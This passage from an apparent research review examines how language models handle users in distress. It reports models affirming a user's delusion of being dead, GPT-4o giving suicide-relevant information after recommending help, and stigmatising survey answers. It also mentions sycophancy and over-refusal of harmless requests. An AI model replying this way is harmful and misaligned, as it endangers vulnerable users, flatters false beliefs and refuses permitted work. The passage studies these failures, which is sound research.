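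As with the other SURF results, these figures don't measure how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use. Haiku 4.5 did best here but was among the worst for refusing harmless requests and contradicting users, so this ranking doesn't reflect a general difference in quality.

The explanation based on accidental cues fits these cases well. Few coding examples are likely to contain a personal plea, so a model could learn to give purely technical replies to messages that contain code. Some feature of the parent's message may have resembled the riddles in Anthropic's training data. But it isn't proven that the finetuning data caused these replies, because Murray and colleagues traced failures to their sources only in Tülu 3, and none of the cases they traced or tested by retraining involved distress.

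Tülu 3 would be a good model for testing this, because its data is public and SURF easily found analytic failures in it. A researcher could add coding requests that show signs of distress, paired with responses that address both the code and the person, and finetune the model again. If the failures became rarer, the lack of such examples in the original data would be at least part of the cause.

### Delusions, suicidal thoughts and stigma

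A reply can notice a user's distress and still support a dangerous belief or plan. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) wrote ten test messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessions and compulsions. For each message, they set one question for judging whether a reply is appropriate. In one message, the user writes that they know they are dead, and the reply must tell them that they are probably alive. In another, a user who has just lost a job asks a factual question whose answer could help in a suicide attempt, so the reply must withhold the answer.

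GPT-4o rated the replies, including its own, but on a sample of 100, its ratings closely matched those of a mental health practitioner and a computer scientist. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models replied appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. The models did well on mania and replied appropriately to about 80% of the messages with suicidal thoughts. For delusions, GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model replied appropriately only about 45% of the time.

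No model told the user who claimed to be dead that they were alive, although all of them asked to hear more. Noni, a chatbot on the therapy platform 7cups, wrote of "difficult feelings after passing away". We would expect this kind of reply given Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' argument, since it acknowledges the user's feelings and never questions the belief. In some conversations with the user who had lost a job, GPT-4o recommended professional help, as it had evidently learned to do, but then answered the factual question as usual.

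These failures occurred even though the system prompt summarised clinical guidelines, including rules against colluding with delusions or enabling suicidal thoughts. Moore and colleagues report that this prompt greatly improved the replies compared with no system prompt. Larger models did no better overall than smaller ones from the same family.

Moore and colleagues think sycophancy is the likely reason models go along with delusions, but they did not test this, which they could have done by comparing the replies of models known to be more or less sycophantic. A reply that only asks the user to say more is also weaker evidence of sycophancy than one that agrees. The delusion scores rest on only two messages. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages don't describe current chatbots.

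In a separate experiment, Moore and colleagues tested models for stigma. They gave the models short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or only everyday troubles, and asked questions from an American survey, such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75%. None of the models gave such answers about people with everyday troubles. Every model answered that it would be unwilling to have a person with alcohol dependence marry into the family.

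The therapist prompt left stigma unchanged or reduced it, with one exception, so it is unlikely to be the cause. The stigma could come from pretraining text, which contains many stigmatising views, from finetuning, which could have taught models to be cautious about anything that sounds risky, or from both. The study did not test base models, which could have helped separate these possibilities. It is unclear whether a model that gives stigmatising answers in a multiple-choice survey would treat a patient worse in conversation.

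Moore and colleagues also mention a teenager's suicide in February 2024 and call a Character.ai chatbot's role in it arguable. They did not investigate the case, and their experiments can't show what caused it.

### Earlier messages and long conversations

Most of these tests use a single message, but a person in crisis may talk to a chatbot for hours. To see whether earlier conversation matters, Moore and colleagues also placed their messages after 50, 100, 150 or more turns of a real therapy session with a client who had the same symptom. This slightly improved the replies on average. But a human therapist had written all the earlier replies, and the test message often did not follow naturally from the session. So the result can't show whether a model's replies would get worse over a long conversation in which it had written the earlier replies itself.

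Baldo and colleagues' sessions show how much a human therapist's earlier turns can influence a model. When a therapist had begun an exercise, such as imagining a feared situation, the models continued it and built skills at close to the human rate. When the models led the session, they almost never started such an exercise, and GPT-5.6 Terra asked questions only about half as often. The client was simulated in one condition and real in the other, so the earlier therapist turns may not account for the whole difference. The effect of those turns comes from their content rather than the length of the conversation.

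Some models repeated the same kind of move in the sessions they led. In one session, GLM 5.2 brought up concrete plans for the coming week five times between the 53% and 69% marks. The human therapists in Baldo and colleagues' examples made a plan, explored other subjects for about 60 turns, and returned to planning near the end.

A long conversation could weaken a safeguard in at least two ways. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues point out that a model can take in only a limited amount of text, such as 128,000 tokens for Llama 3. Once a conversation exceeds that limit, a mention of suicidal thoughts at the start may no longer affect the reply. A safeguard could also fade much sooner if the model learned it mainly from short conversations. Tülu 3 denied real inventions less often when other exchanges came first, possibly because the input then looked less like its training examples. That was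 an improvement, but the same process could also weaken a response that developers want to keep.

The second explanation is inferred from one habit in one model. A direct test would put the same crisis message after short and long conversations in which the model had written its own replies. Some of the long conversations would need to be about unrelated subjects, to separate the effect of length from the effect of the model slowly coming to agree with a delusion.

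### Finetuning on therapy conversations

If finetuning pairs largely determine these replies, training on suitable conversations should improve them. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues recommend this and mention real therapy sessions as a possible source. Moore and colleagues tested commercial chatbots including Serena, which its developers had trained on therapy transcripts. Serena withheld the dangerous information from the user who had lost a job, but did not tell the user who claimed to be dead that they were alive. One reply to each message is too little evidence to judge the method, and people with that delusion may be rare in the transcripts. Still, general training on therapy was evidently not enough to produce the right response to this message.

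Therabot, a model finetuned on curated mental health conversations, provides more encouraging evidence. In a four-week randomised trial by Heinz and colleagues, as Moore and colleagues summarise it, people who used Therabot improved more on several common conditions than people on a waiting list. The trial did not test the model without this finetuning, so the benefit may have come from having any chatbot to talk to. It also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. A second model checked conversations for signs of crisis, and clinicians reviewed every message Therabot sent and corrected unsafe or false advice.
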